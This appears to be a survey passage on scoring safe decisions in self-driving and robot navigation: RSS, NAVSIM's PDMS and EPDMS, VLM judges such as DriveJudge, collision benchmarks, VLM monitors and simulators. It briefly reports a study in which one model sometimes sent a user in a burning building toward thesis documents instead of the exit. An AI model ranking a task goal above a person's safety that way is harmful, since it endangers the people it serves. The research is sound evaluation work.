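Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 while braking. The front car covers 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 40.4 metres. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

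| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 7 m/s² or harder | 16.8 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Cautious values protect against more situations but make the car hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values. Once the values are fixed, a car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never run into the car in front, unless that car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverses.

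RSS also covers road users the car cannot see. The car must allow for a hidden person or vehicle moving at any speed that is reasonable for the place. That surely includes someone walking onto a crosswalk, so the car that passed the van could fail a check based on RSS. But RSS also lets the car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dart into the road, an assumption many driving instructors would reject.

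Under RSS, having the right of way does not excuse a car from braking. If its light turns green while another car is stuck in the junction, it must brake for that car if it has room. But if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A car can therefore pass every RSS check and still be in a fatal collision.

### The NAVSIM scores

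RSS checks one relation between two road users, but researchers comparing driving models usually want a single score for a whole trajectory. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the most widely used one, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). A program simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then applies five rules using annotated positions and maps, which are privileged information, meaning they are available to the verifier but not to the policy.

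- No at-fault collision (NC) is 0 if the car hits a road user, ½ if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- Drivable area (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- Time to collision (TTC) is 0 if the car would soon hit something by continuing at its current speed and heading.
- Ego progress (EP) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
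- Comfort (C) is 0 if the car accelerates or brakes too abruptly.

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

The first two rules multiply the rest, so a collision with a road user brings the whole score to zero.

Apply this to the hidden crosswalk. The fast car covers 52 metres in four seconds. Nobody was there, so the reference planner does the same, and the fast car scores 1 on every rule. A careful car slows gently to 10 metres per second and covers 43 metres, which makes its progress 0.83:

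$$1\times 1\times\frac{5\times 0.83+5\times 1+2\times 1}{12}=0.93$$

The careful car loses points for its caution. If someone had stepped out in the recording, the fast car would have scored 0 for the same decision. PDMS scores a path by what it would have led to in that particular recording, so a decision can score well through luck.

PDMS also ignores traffic lights and stop signs. The extended version, EPDMS, adds traffic lights (TLC) and driving direction (DDC) to the multipliers. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, give its current form:

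$$\mathrm{EPDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\mathrm{DDC}\times\mathrm{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}$$

LK stands for lane keeping. HC and EC are comfort rules. HC compares the path with the car's recent motion, and EC compares it with the car's previous plan.

The score for every rule except EC also passes through a filter, according to *Vault* (2026). If the recorded human driver scored 0 on a rule, the filter gives the model a 1 on that rule, as *PlanWAM* (2026) explains. A model is therefore not penalised for briefly using the opposite lane to get round an obstacle if the human driver did the same. Nor is it penalised for running a red light if the human ran it, and Cao and colleagues warn that human driving is not always a gold standard for safety. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected the program that applies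 the filter, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from the old and new versions separately. The two sets of scores are not comparable.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Another approach is to ask people which paths are good. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo of unusual situations, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. They argue that PDMS needs an annotated position for every hazard, which is impractical for a flock of birds. They also object that it lowers a car's score for leaving the road even in an emergency.

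For the Rater Feedback Score, experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment in each recording. At least one path must score above 6. A model's path gets a score based on the rated path it most resembles. At the hidden crosswalk, raters might give 9 to the path that slows and 4 to the one that doesn't, even though neither hits anybody. The final score is the average across eleven categories of scene.

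This method can reward caution that doesn't show in the recording, but it needs expert ratings for every scene. It also shares some of ADE's weakness, because a safe path that resembles none of the three may score badly. There is also no public guide to what separates a 7 from an 8. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two of the best published methods at 7.84 and 7.86 on Waymo's hidden test, and it is hard to know whether that difference matters on the road.

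### A truck in the lane

Fixed rules work worst when good driving means breaking one. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car can move left to pass it, staying 0.8 metres from the lane centre for three seconds, or slow down behind it. The lane-keeping rule allows a car to be more than half a metre from the centre for at most two seconds, so passing the truck would break it.

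| | Passes the truck | Slows behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 1 |
| All other rules | 1 | 1 |
| EPDMS without the human filter | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| EPDMS if the human driver also failed lane keeping | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Without the filter, the car that stays behind the truck gets the higher EPDMS score unless its progress score is more than 0.4 lower, because lane keeping has a weight of 2 and progress has a weight of 5. If the truck blocked the whole lane and the car had to enter the opposite one, the driving-direction rule could reduce the car's score to zero. The filter fixes the problem only when the recorded driver made the same choice.

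*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected cases of this kind. The researchers noticed that the human drivers in NAVSIM's test recordings averaged only 0.90 on EPDMS, losing many of their points on lane keeping and progress. They then built 5,730 pairs, each with the human's path and an alternative. In some pairs, one path kept to the lane and the other made more progress. In the rest, the paths differed only in progress. One of the researchers chose the better path in each of the 1,166 test pairs.

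EPDMS agreed with the annotator in 41.4% of the pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Much of this is due to how the researchers built the pairs. In 503 of them, the alternative made more progress than the human path and was otherwise equal, so EPDMS necessarily scored it higher. The annotator preferred the slower human path in 304 of those pairs, so EPDMS could agree in at most 199. Song and colleagues also give the formula without the human filter, which would have removed the penalty for many of the human drivers' lane departures. The result shows that the rules miss something in these scenes, but it doesn't estimate how often they are wrong in ordinary traffic.

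The researchers then trained a judge, also called DriveCritic, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The judge receives three camera images, an overhead map with both paths, the car's current motion, and the lane-keeping and progress scores. It writes out its reasoning and picks a path. Its choice matched the annotator's 76.0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training.

That is a large improvement, but always choosing the human's path would have been right in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The model's input didn't identify the human's path, but its training labels always marked that path as better in pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, so it may have learned partly to recognise human driving. It also chose a different path in about 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

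### Letting a model choose the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses a VLM to decide which rules make sense in the scene and a program to measure whether the car followed them. This avoids asking the VLM to judge distances, which the spatial tests showed to be a weakness.

The samples come from stretches of NVIDIA's public driving recordings where the human driver scored badly on the EPDMS rules. Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in context, producing 33,577 labelled two-second samples, 15.3% of them failures. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck counted as reasonable, but staying in the opposite lane too long did not.

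The judge, a version of Qwen3 with 2 or 8 billion parameters, receives four frames showing the front view and an overhead map, with the car's path drawn on both. It marks each of seven rules as "useful" or "questionable". If $g_m$ is 1 for a useful rule and 0 for a questionable one, $s_m$ is the car's score on that rule and $w_m$ is its weight, then

$$S=\prod_{m\in\text{penalties}}\big(g_m s_m+1-g_m\big)\times\frac{\sum_{m\in\text{averaged}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m\in\text{averaged}} g_m w_m}$$

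A penalty rule that the judge switches off becomes a harmless factor of 1. An averaged rule drops out of both the sum and the divisor. For the car that passes the truck, switching off lane keeping in the EPDMS example gives

$$\frac{5\times 0.9+5+2+2}{14}=0.96$$

The car that slows behind the truck now gets 0.89, so the order reverses without any need for a human driver who did the same. (DriveJudge has one comfort rule instead of two, which changes these figures slightly but not the order.)

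Sun and colleagues tested the judge on 1,083 samples, 23.3% of them failures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Average precision measures how well the lowest scores identify the failures. Both are in percent.

| | AUC | Average precision for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 23.3 |
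| GPT-5.4, giving a score directly | 48.6 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3.1, giving a score directly | 56.6 | 26.3 |
| EPDMS | 57.7 | 26.3 |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9 | 59.0 |

EPDMS was at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked scenes in which its rules gave human drivers low scores. The human filter could not help, because the researchers were scoring the human's own driving and the filter would have excused nearly all of it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini had no training on this task. Two trained versions of the 2-billion-parameter model provide a fairer comparison. The one that gave a score directly reached an AUC of 68.7, and the one that chose rules reached 78.0. Separating the choice of rules from the measurement therefore seems to help, apart from any benefit of training.

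DriveJudge also did better on the DriveCritic pairs, after the researchers removed about a quarter of the test set as too ambiguous. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with the human preference in 82.8% of the remaining pairs, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS. Always choosing the path with the lower ADE, which in these pairs is the human driver's, matched the preference 70.5% of the time.

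### Could the judge excuse real violations?

A judge that can waive rules might waive the one a dangerous driver has just broken. The failure-detection results are somewhat reassuring, because DriveJudge scores far above chance, while a judge that excused everything would score near it. But an average precision of 59% still leaves many failures mixed in with reasonable driving. DriveJudge's best accuracy on the same test is 84.0%, compared with 76.7% for calling every sample reasonable.

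In the training labels, Sun and colleagues switched a rule off whenever annotators had called the driving reasonable and the car had scored below a threshold on that rule. If annotators had called the driving unreasonable, every rule stayed on. The right label therefore depends on both the scene and whether the car was driven well. The judge can see the car's path, so it may first rate the driving and then choose rules that fit that rating. If the rating is wrong, the rule the judge waives is likely to be the one that would have caught the mistake. Sun and colleagues do not report how often a waiver turned a failure into a pass.

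Under its instructions, the judge must always treat the two collision rules as critical, but the formula allows it to switch them off like any other rule. A simple safeguard would be to make them impossible to waive. DriveJudge can also miss violations when every rule is on. One of the annotators' examples of unreasonable driving is a car that runs a red light, but none of the seven rules concerns traffic lights, so that car could still get full marks if it hit nobody.

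All eight existing planners scored higher on DriveJudge than on EPDMS, with the best planner's score rising from 0.865 to 0.924. The researchers conclude that fixed rules undervalue these planners, which is plausible given the truck example. But a judge that was too lenient would also raise the scores, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers can often sensibly pass a stopped delivery truck, but passing a stopped school bus may be illegal and dangerous. In the United States, drivers must generally stop when the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and on most undivided roads this applies to oncoming traffic too. Children may be about to cross, and the bus often hides them.

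In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo after one of its driverless cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar violations. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and corrected it with an update, but the district reported further cases. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

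The scores in this section would not have caught the problem. A car waiting on the other side of the road, facing the bus, can score 1 on EPDMS if it drives on, stays in its lane and hits nobody. If it keeps waiting, its progress is 0 and its score is 11/16, or 0.69. If the recorded driver also waited, the human filter raises the score for waiting to 1 but does not lower the score for driving on. DriveJudge could reach the same tie by switching off the progress rule, but it has no rule about school buses, which it would need to fail the car that drove past.

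## Safe decisions in robot navigation: reaching the goal without harm

Standard tests of indoor robots mostly measure whether the robot reaches its goal. A robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the fridge can score as well as one that touches nothing, so checking whether a robot's decisions were safe requires other measurements.

### Success rate and SPL

In vision-and-language navigation, the robot moves until its policy outputs "stop". An attempt, or episode, succeeds if the robot stops close enough to the goal, and the success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) argues for requiring a deliberate stop because a robot that passes the goal may not have recognised it. The paper suggests a maximum distance from the goal of twice the robot's width, or 0.4 metres for a robot 20 centimetres wide.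 Instruction-following tests typically allow 3 metres, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*.

Anderson and colleagues also proposed success weighted by path length (SPL), which lowers the score for detours. A failed episode scores 0. With $\ell$ as the length of the shortest route and $p$ as the distance the robot travelled, a successful one scores

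$$\text{episode score}=\min\left(1,\frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

and SPL is the average score over all episodes.

Suppose the shortest route to the fridge is 10 metres. One robot scrapes along the hallway wall and clips a table. Another keeps half a metre away from everything and goes around two people who are talking. A third drives past the fridge and stops in the next room.

| | Distance travelled | Success | SPL |
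|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes the wall | 10.5 m | 1 | 0.95 |
| Keeps its distance | 12.5 m | 1 | 0.80 |
| Stops in the next room | 14 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot that scrapes the wall can get the best score under Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). The metric slightly encourages such driving, because the shortest route passes close to corners. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) makes this criticism and adds that pausing or turning on the spot does not lower the score. Anderson and colleagues suggested counting contacts with obstacles, but only as an optional addition.

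### Contact during successful episodes

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measured how often robots reach the goal unsafely. Its benchmark, VLN-SAFE, tested six published policies on 1,839 instructions in simulated buildings that the policies had not seen in training. The simulator, Habitat, treats the robot as an upright cylinder on a map of walkable floor. If a forward step would take the cylinder off that floor, Habitat shortens the step and the benchmark counts a collision.

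A setting determines whether the robot then glides along the edge of the obstacle (sliding, the usual choice) or stays roughly where it was (blocking). The last column of the table shows the effect of a collision guard, explained below.

| Policy | Success, sliding | Successes that included contact, sliding | Success, blocking | Success, blocking with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
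| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 10.4% | Not tested |

OmniNav has the highest success rate when sliding is allowed, but more than half of its successes included contact. If we count only successes without contact, it drops to 29.2% and fourth place, behind ETP-R1 (37.7%), StreamVLN and ETPNav. The median first contact came 32–46% of the way through the episode, so these were not just bumps against the goal at the end. ETP-R1's successes with contact averaged five collision steps.

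Turning sliding off lowered success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Between 44% and 91% of the successful runs that had included contact became failures, compared with 11–42% of those without contact. The policies probably learned to navigate with sliding on, so part of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar setting. Even so, the setting affects success more than many differences between published methods do, and Pham and colleagues found only three papers that stated whether sliding was on.

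The measured collision rate also depends on how a program detects collisions. Some programs infer a collision when the robot fails to move. With sliding, the robot usually still moves after touching an obstacle, so this check missed 78–88% of the episodes with contact. It would have found contact in 6.4% of ETP-R1's successful episodes instead of 41.7%.

### Predicting a collision and steering away

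Pham and colleagues tested whether signals from three sources could warn of a collision at each decision: the policy's own scores for its options, the clearance ahead calculated from depth images, and a record of places where the robot had already tried to move forward and stalled. The AUC here measures how reliably a signal ranks decisions followed by a collision within three steps above all other decisions, with 0.5 as chance.

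| Signal | AUC, all decisions | AUC where the robot has not stalled before |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own scores | 0.30–0.67 | 0.48–0.65 |
| Clearance from depth images | 0.76–0.83 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Record of earlier stalls | 0.86–0.98 | No warning possible |

An AUC of 0.30 is still informative, since reversing the signal would give 0.70. But the direction changes from policy to policy, so a monitor using these scores would need separate calibration for each. The record of stalls does so well because a policy that has run into a wall often keeps pushing. The record can't predict the first contact, which matters most if the obstacle is a glass cabinet.

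The guard uses the two better signals and leaves the policy unchanged. Before each forward step, it checks whether the robot has already stalled at this position and heading, and whether the step would end less than 5 centimetres from an obstacle. If either is true, it cancels the step and looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees, that leaves room for two steps. The robot turns, takes one step if that is also clear, and returns control to the policy. After cancelling three steps in a row because of the obstacle-distance check, the guard allows such steps so that it doesn't trap the robot.

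Pham and colleagues tested the guard on five of the six policies. With blocking, it removed 62–98% of collision steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. With sliding, success hardly changed in the four policies tested, but the share of all episodes that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

These figures could overstate safety. For four of the five policies, at least 93% of the gain in success under blocking came from episodes in which the robot would otherwise have got stuck, and many of those episodes had already included a collision. StreamVLN's success rate rose from 27.7% to 50.1%, but its rate of success without contact rose only from 22.8% to 29.7%. The share of its successes that included contact therefore rose from about 18% to 41%. This share also rose for CMA and OmniNav. The guard reduces the total number of collisions, but much of the success it adds comes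 from robots recovering after a collision.

Tests with parts of the guard removed support this reading. For ETP-R1, the record of stalls alone produced the whole gain in success but did not improve contact-free success. The depth check alone produced all of the contact-free gain. A version with perfect knowledge of the walkable floor reached 61.3% contact-free success, compared with 39.2% for the real guard, so better obstacle detection could still help a lot.

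A collision here means only that the simulator shortened a step. The benchmark doesn't record force, speed or what the robot hit, and nobody has tried the guard on a physical robot.

### The same policies with physical bodies

A robot simulated as a cylinder gliding over a floor plan cannot trip. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved existing policies into VLN-PE, a physics simulator where the policies control a humanoid, four-legged or wheeled robot. The researchers left out routes with stairs because their walking controller could not manage them reliably.

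The reported overall loss is 34% of the original success rate. The reported drops for three policies on the humanoid are larger, at 10, 16 and 18 percentage points, or roughly 40–50% of the original rates. With NaVid, the best of these policies, the robot succeeded in 22.4% of episodes and fell in 8.6%, compared with 16.0% and 15.1% for CMA.

Some of the loss came from what the robot could see. CMA succeeded in only 4.7% of episodes on the four-legged robot, whose camera is about half a metre above the ground. Training on data from all three robots as well as the original simulator raised this to 23.8%. Dim light cut the success rate of NaVid, which uses only colour images, from 22.4% to 10.0%, but barely changed the rates of two policies that also use depth.

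Walking also reduced success. A version of CMA trained on smooth, gliding motion succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the humanoid glided in the test. When the humanoid had to walk, success dropped to 13.5% and the robot fell in a quarter of episodes. Training on walking data raised success to 18.8%, but the robot still fell in 18.6% of episodes. Falls can injure people or break the robot, but neither success rate nor SPL measures them.

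### Recognising contact before and after it happens

A VLM that monitors the robot could in principle trigger a stop before a collision. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested this with TouchSafeBench. They simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot and a person share a home, and the simulator recorded every contact. From these they took 450 short clips for each of two tasks. In one, the model has to classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it has to predict whether either kind of contact will happen within roughly a second. Some of the safe clips are near misses, where the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person but touches nothing.

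The main score is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of real cases it catches. In the table, "two cameras" means one on the robot's arm and one at the person's head, and "four cameras" adds two outside views.

| | Present contact, two cameras | Present contact, four cameras | Early warning, four cameras | False alarms on near misses, four cameras |
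|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 58.3 | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

The highest score for present contact was 56.2. The highest for early warning was 51.2, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached with coloured depth images from two cameras. With two cameras, the expert was only about 7 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on present contact, so much of the difficulty lies in what the cameras show. The lead grew to 18 points with four cameras. (The expert saw the four-camera clips last, so practice may account for some of that.)

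Averaged over all models and inputs, accuracy was 39% when the robot was touching the person and 21% when it was touching the surroundings. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. When contact with the surroundings was imminent, the models named the person instead in about half of their errors. The policies in VLN-SAFE often bumped into walls and furniture, so these VLMs would be weakest as monitors where the robots most need one.

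Depth images alone lowered GPT-5.5's score for present contact from 50.9 to 38.3. Pham and colleagues used ordinary geometry to get useful warnings from depth images. The comparison is not exact, because their guard also used a view in every direction and the size of the robot's body, but it suggests that a VLM should not measure clearance.

The weakness also appeared outside simulation. From recordings of a real robot among people, GPT-5.5 had to judge whether the robot was within a metre of someone. It was right 52% of the time on this two-way choice, and its distance estimates correlated at only 0.24 with the measured distances.

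### Whether a warning comes at a useful time

A warning helps only if the robot still has time to act on it. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) required a minimum lead time of

$$T_{\text{required}}=T_{\text{reaction}}+\frac{v}{b}+T_{\text{margin}}$$

where *v* is the robot's speed and *b* its braking rate. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs one second to stop. With half a second to react and half a second of margin, the warning must come at least two seconds ahead. Farooq and colleagues also set an upper limit, between one and five seconds earlier than this minimum, beyond which a warning counts as too early.

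The November 2026 study used 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of three real robots. Three open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision), given no special training, labelled each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The researchers tested 96 configurations, varying how many past frames the models received and whether they also got speed and laser-scanner data.

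The best accuracy was 73.4%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views during near-contact may be partly responsible.

For early warning, they counted "potentially unsafe" as the alarm and checked it against 86 unsafe events. Two InternVL configurations gave some warning before 84 of them (97.7%). This coverage is a weak measure on its own, because a model that always raised the alarm would score close to 100%. InternVL with two frames gave the most well-timed warnings, but only for 19 of the 86 events (22.1%), even with the widest time window. It warned too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and missed seven. An early alarm might still slow the robot usefully if it continued until the event. These VLMs are small and no longer new,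 but the larger ones in TouchSafeBench also raised many false alarms.

### When the goal competes with safety

A robot may detect a danger correctly and still prioritize something else. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave language models and VLMs from 2024 and 2025 several small navigation problems, and repeated each text problem 100 times per model.

In one problem, the model draws a route on a grid of text characters whose cells are free, blocked or unknown. On one map, every route to the goal crosses an unknown cell. The model can assume that unknown cells are passable and draw a route, or assume that they are not and answer that no route exists. Han and colleagues accept both answers. GPT-5 gave a valid response in 93% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in none.

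GPT-5's 93% includes runs in which it changed its policy on unknown cells. On another map, which had a route through known cells, it assumed in every run that unknown cells were impassable. When that assumption put the goal out of reach, GPT-5 kept the assumption in only 27% of runs, so in about 66% it must have drawn a route through an unknown cell. A robot that did this would be like the car that passes the parked van at full speed because the hidden part of the crosswalk might be empty. A stricter test would require the robot to approach slowly and look.

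In another problem, models see five frames from a walk and must say which way the camera turned. GPT-5 answered correctly 64% of the time and most other models between 37% and 53%, with a strong tendency to answer "right".

In the fire problem, the model has to choose a direction in a burning building. With a simple description, every model chose the exit every time. When the researchers added that the user's important thesis materials were in the lab, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67% of runs and sent the user towards the documents in 32%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 still chose the exit every time.

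Han and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always safer. Their comparison supports this with a valid counterexample, but it uses one wording repeated 100 times, and a small change to the prompt might reverse the result. Since GPT-5 already answered this version perfectly, testing its successors would require subtler conflicts, such as a robot that can deliver medicine on time only by squeezing past someone on crutches. TouchSafeBench includes newer models, but it tests their perception rather than their priorities.

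### Moving among people

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HA-VLN 2.0*, added 910 animated people to 90 simulated buildings and wrote 16,844 instructions, many of which mention what the people are doing. An episode succeeds only if the robot stops near the goal and avoids obstacles well. BEVBert, one of the better policies, succeeded in 21% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings after training on this benchmark. Its collision rate was 55%. *HCSG* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, defines this rate as the share of episodes with at least one collision with a person.

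Step length, like sliding, can make a policy look safer. The simulator checked for collisions only at the end of each step. When Dong and colleagues lengthened BEVBert's steps from 25 centimetres to 1 metre, its collision rate fell from 55% to 26% and its success rate rose to 26%, because the robot could jump past people. When they checked for collisions every 25 centimetres along the longer step, the success rate dropped to nearly zero.

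A robot can also harm people without touching them, by passing uncomfortably close or blocking their way. Tests set different limits on how close a robot may pass. Suppose a robot passes 1.1 metres from someone. Farooq and colleagues would label that "potentially unsafe" in one of their indoor datasets, where the limit is 1.2 metres. TouchSafeBench would count it as a safe near miss. HA-VLN uses a 3-metre threshold when robots jump between fixed viewpoints, but when they move continuously it registers a problem only if the robot and the person overlap. No single distance will suit every place, since a 3-metre rule would stop a robot from passing anyone in an ordinary corridor.

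Distance from people is also a poor measure of obstruction. If a robot waits in a doorway and blocks two people standing 3 metres away, it has touched nobody and kept its distance. Waiting doesn't lengthen its path, so it can still get an SPL of 1.

A more useful definition would count a decision as harmful if someone has to stop, step aside or change route because of the robot, or if the robot comes closer than that person is willing to accept. A simulator could test the first condition, which is causal, by running the same scene with and without the robot. The simulated people would have to react to the robot, but those in HA-VLN play back fixed motions of up to 120 frames.

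The second part depends on the person. Munje and colleagues, who built the SocialNav-SUB questions about real crowds, found that people often disagreed about the same scene. Their annotators were online participants watching recordings. They could judge whether a pedestrian seemed to make way for the robot, but only the pedestrian could say whether the robot felt too close.

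## Simulators and what they can establish

A simulator can run the same scene with and without a robot, and repeat a trial as often as a tester needs. It also keeps an exact record of where everything is, so a verifier doesn't have to estimate distances from pictures. A real car or robot might behave differently from the simulated one, depending on how the simulator produces its scenes.

### From replayed recordings to generated video

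Each kind of simulator responds differently when a driving model brakes a little later for a crosswalk than the driver in the recording did.

NAVSIM, the source of the PDMS score, is still an open-loop test because the model plans only once and the rest of the recording plays regardless of that plan. The model never receives an image from its new position closer to the crosswalk, so it cannot correct its mistake or make it worse.

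NAVSIM v2 adds a second round of planning. Cao and colleagues, who call the method pseudo-simulation, rebuilt each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from a new position. They prepared about 12 views per scene from places where a car might be four seconds later, half a metre apart across the road and 5 metres apart along it. The model plans from the real images and then from every prepared view. A view counts for more if it lies close to $\hat{x}$, the point where the first plan ended. With $s_1$ as the score of the first plan, and $s_{2,i}$ as the score of the plan from the view at position $x_i$,

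$$\text{score}=s_1\times\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. Say that the first plan scores 0.9 and ends exactly at one prepared position, where the second plan scores 1. From half a metre to the side, the model plans a collision and scores 0. With distances in metres, the weights are 1 and 0.29, so the final score is 0.9 × 1/1.29, or 0.70. Other vehicles adjust their speed to the gap ahead of them, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

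CARLA, the most common simulator in closed-loop driving research, uses computer graphics, with towns built by artists and traffic controlled by programs. The model receives new images as it drives, so a car that has braked late can still brake harder. Bench2Drive consists of 220 short CARLA routes. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 80% of its route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34.

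HUGSIM (2024) also works in a closed loop, but it rebuilds real streets from recordings and renders new images wherever the car goes. The images get worse as the car leaves the recorded route, because no camera captured what it would see there. Waymo (2026) points to this weakness when presenting its alternative, the Waymo World Model. This learned model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates camera images and laser scans in response to the car's movements. Engineers can send a recorded drive down a different route, add or move road users, or use a text prompt to add a tornado or an elephant. But generated video doesn't automatically come with the exact positions of objects, so a verifier may lose one of the main benefits of a simulator. When Google DeepMind tested robot policies in video from its Veo model, people had to watch the clips and mark each one as a success or a failure.

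For indoor robots, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim calculates the effects of mass, friction and momentum, whereas Habitat models the robot as a gliding cylinder. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Isaac Sim for a navigation benchmark with 263 hand-made homes, where a robot that hits a table bounces off according to its weight and speed.

### The vehicle-motion shortcut

The best-known warning about open-loop scores came from research using nuScenes, the set of driving recordings behind CausalDriveBench. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on the car's past path, speed and similar data, without any camera or laser input. The average distance between its planned path and the recorded one was about 20% lower than for planners with cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop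 End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that when planners with cameras also received the car's speed, acceleration and turning, these inputs largely determined the planned path.

A model can do well this way because cars mostly keep the same speed and direction. A blind model that always predicts constant speed and direction might miss the recorded path by an average of 0.3 metres on 99 quiet stretches of road. In the crosswalk example, where the driver stops after 25 metres, it would continue for 50 metres, through the crosswalk without slowing, and have an ADE of 11 metres. Its average over all 100 scenes would still be only 0.41 metres.

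*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing still has meaning, and that its problems come from the choice of test scenes and measures. Later results largely support this. On the difficult scenes in NAVSIM v2, a network that received only the car's motion scored 14.1 out of 100 in March 2026, while the best planner with cameras scored 54.5. If the scenes are easy, a planner can score well without cameras even in closed-loop tests. In the DriveMind experiments, a model without cameras did as well in closed loop as one with them.

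### How well the scores agree

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for disagreement between the two kinds of test. Open-loop tests keep the model in situations that a human driver reached and usually leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator's controls and on chance. These are the measured correlations with closed-loop scores, where 1 is perfect agreement:

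| Score | Closed-loop test | Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded path | Bench2Drive | 7 | Not significant |
| PDMS | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.90 (rank order) |
| EPDMS, one round of planning | nuPlan | 83 | 0.83 |
| EPDMS, pseudo-simulation | nuPlan | 83 | 0.89 |

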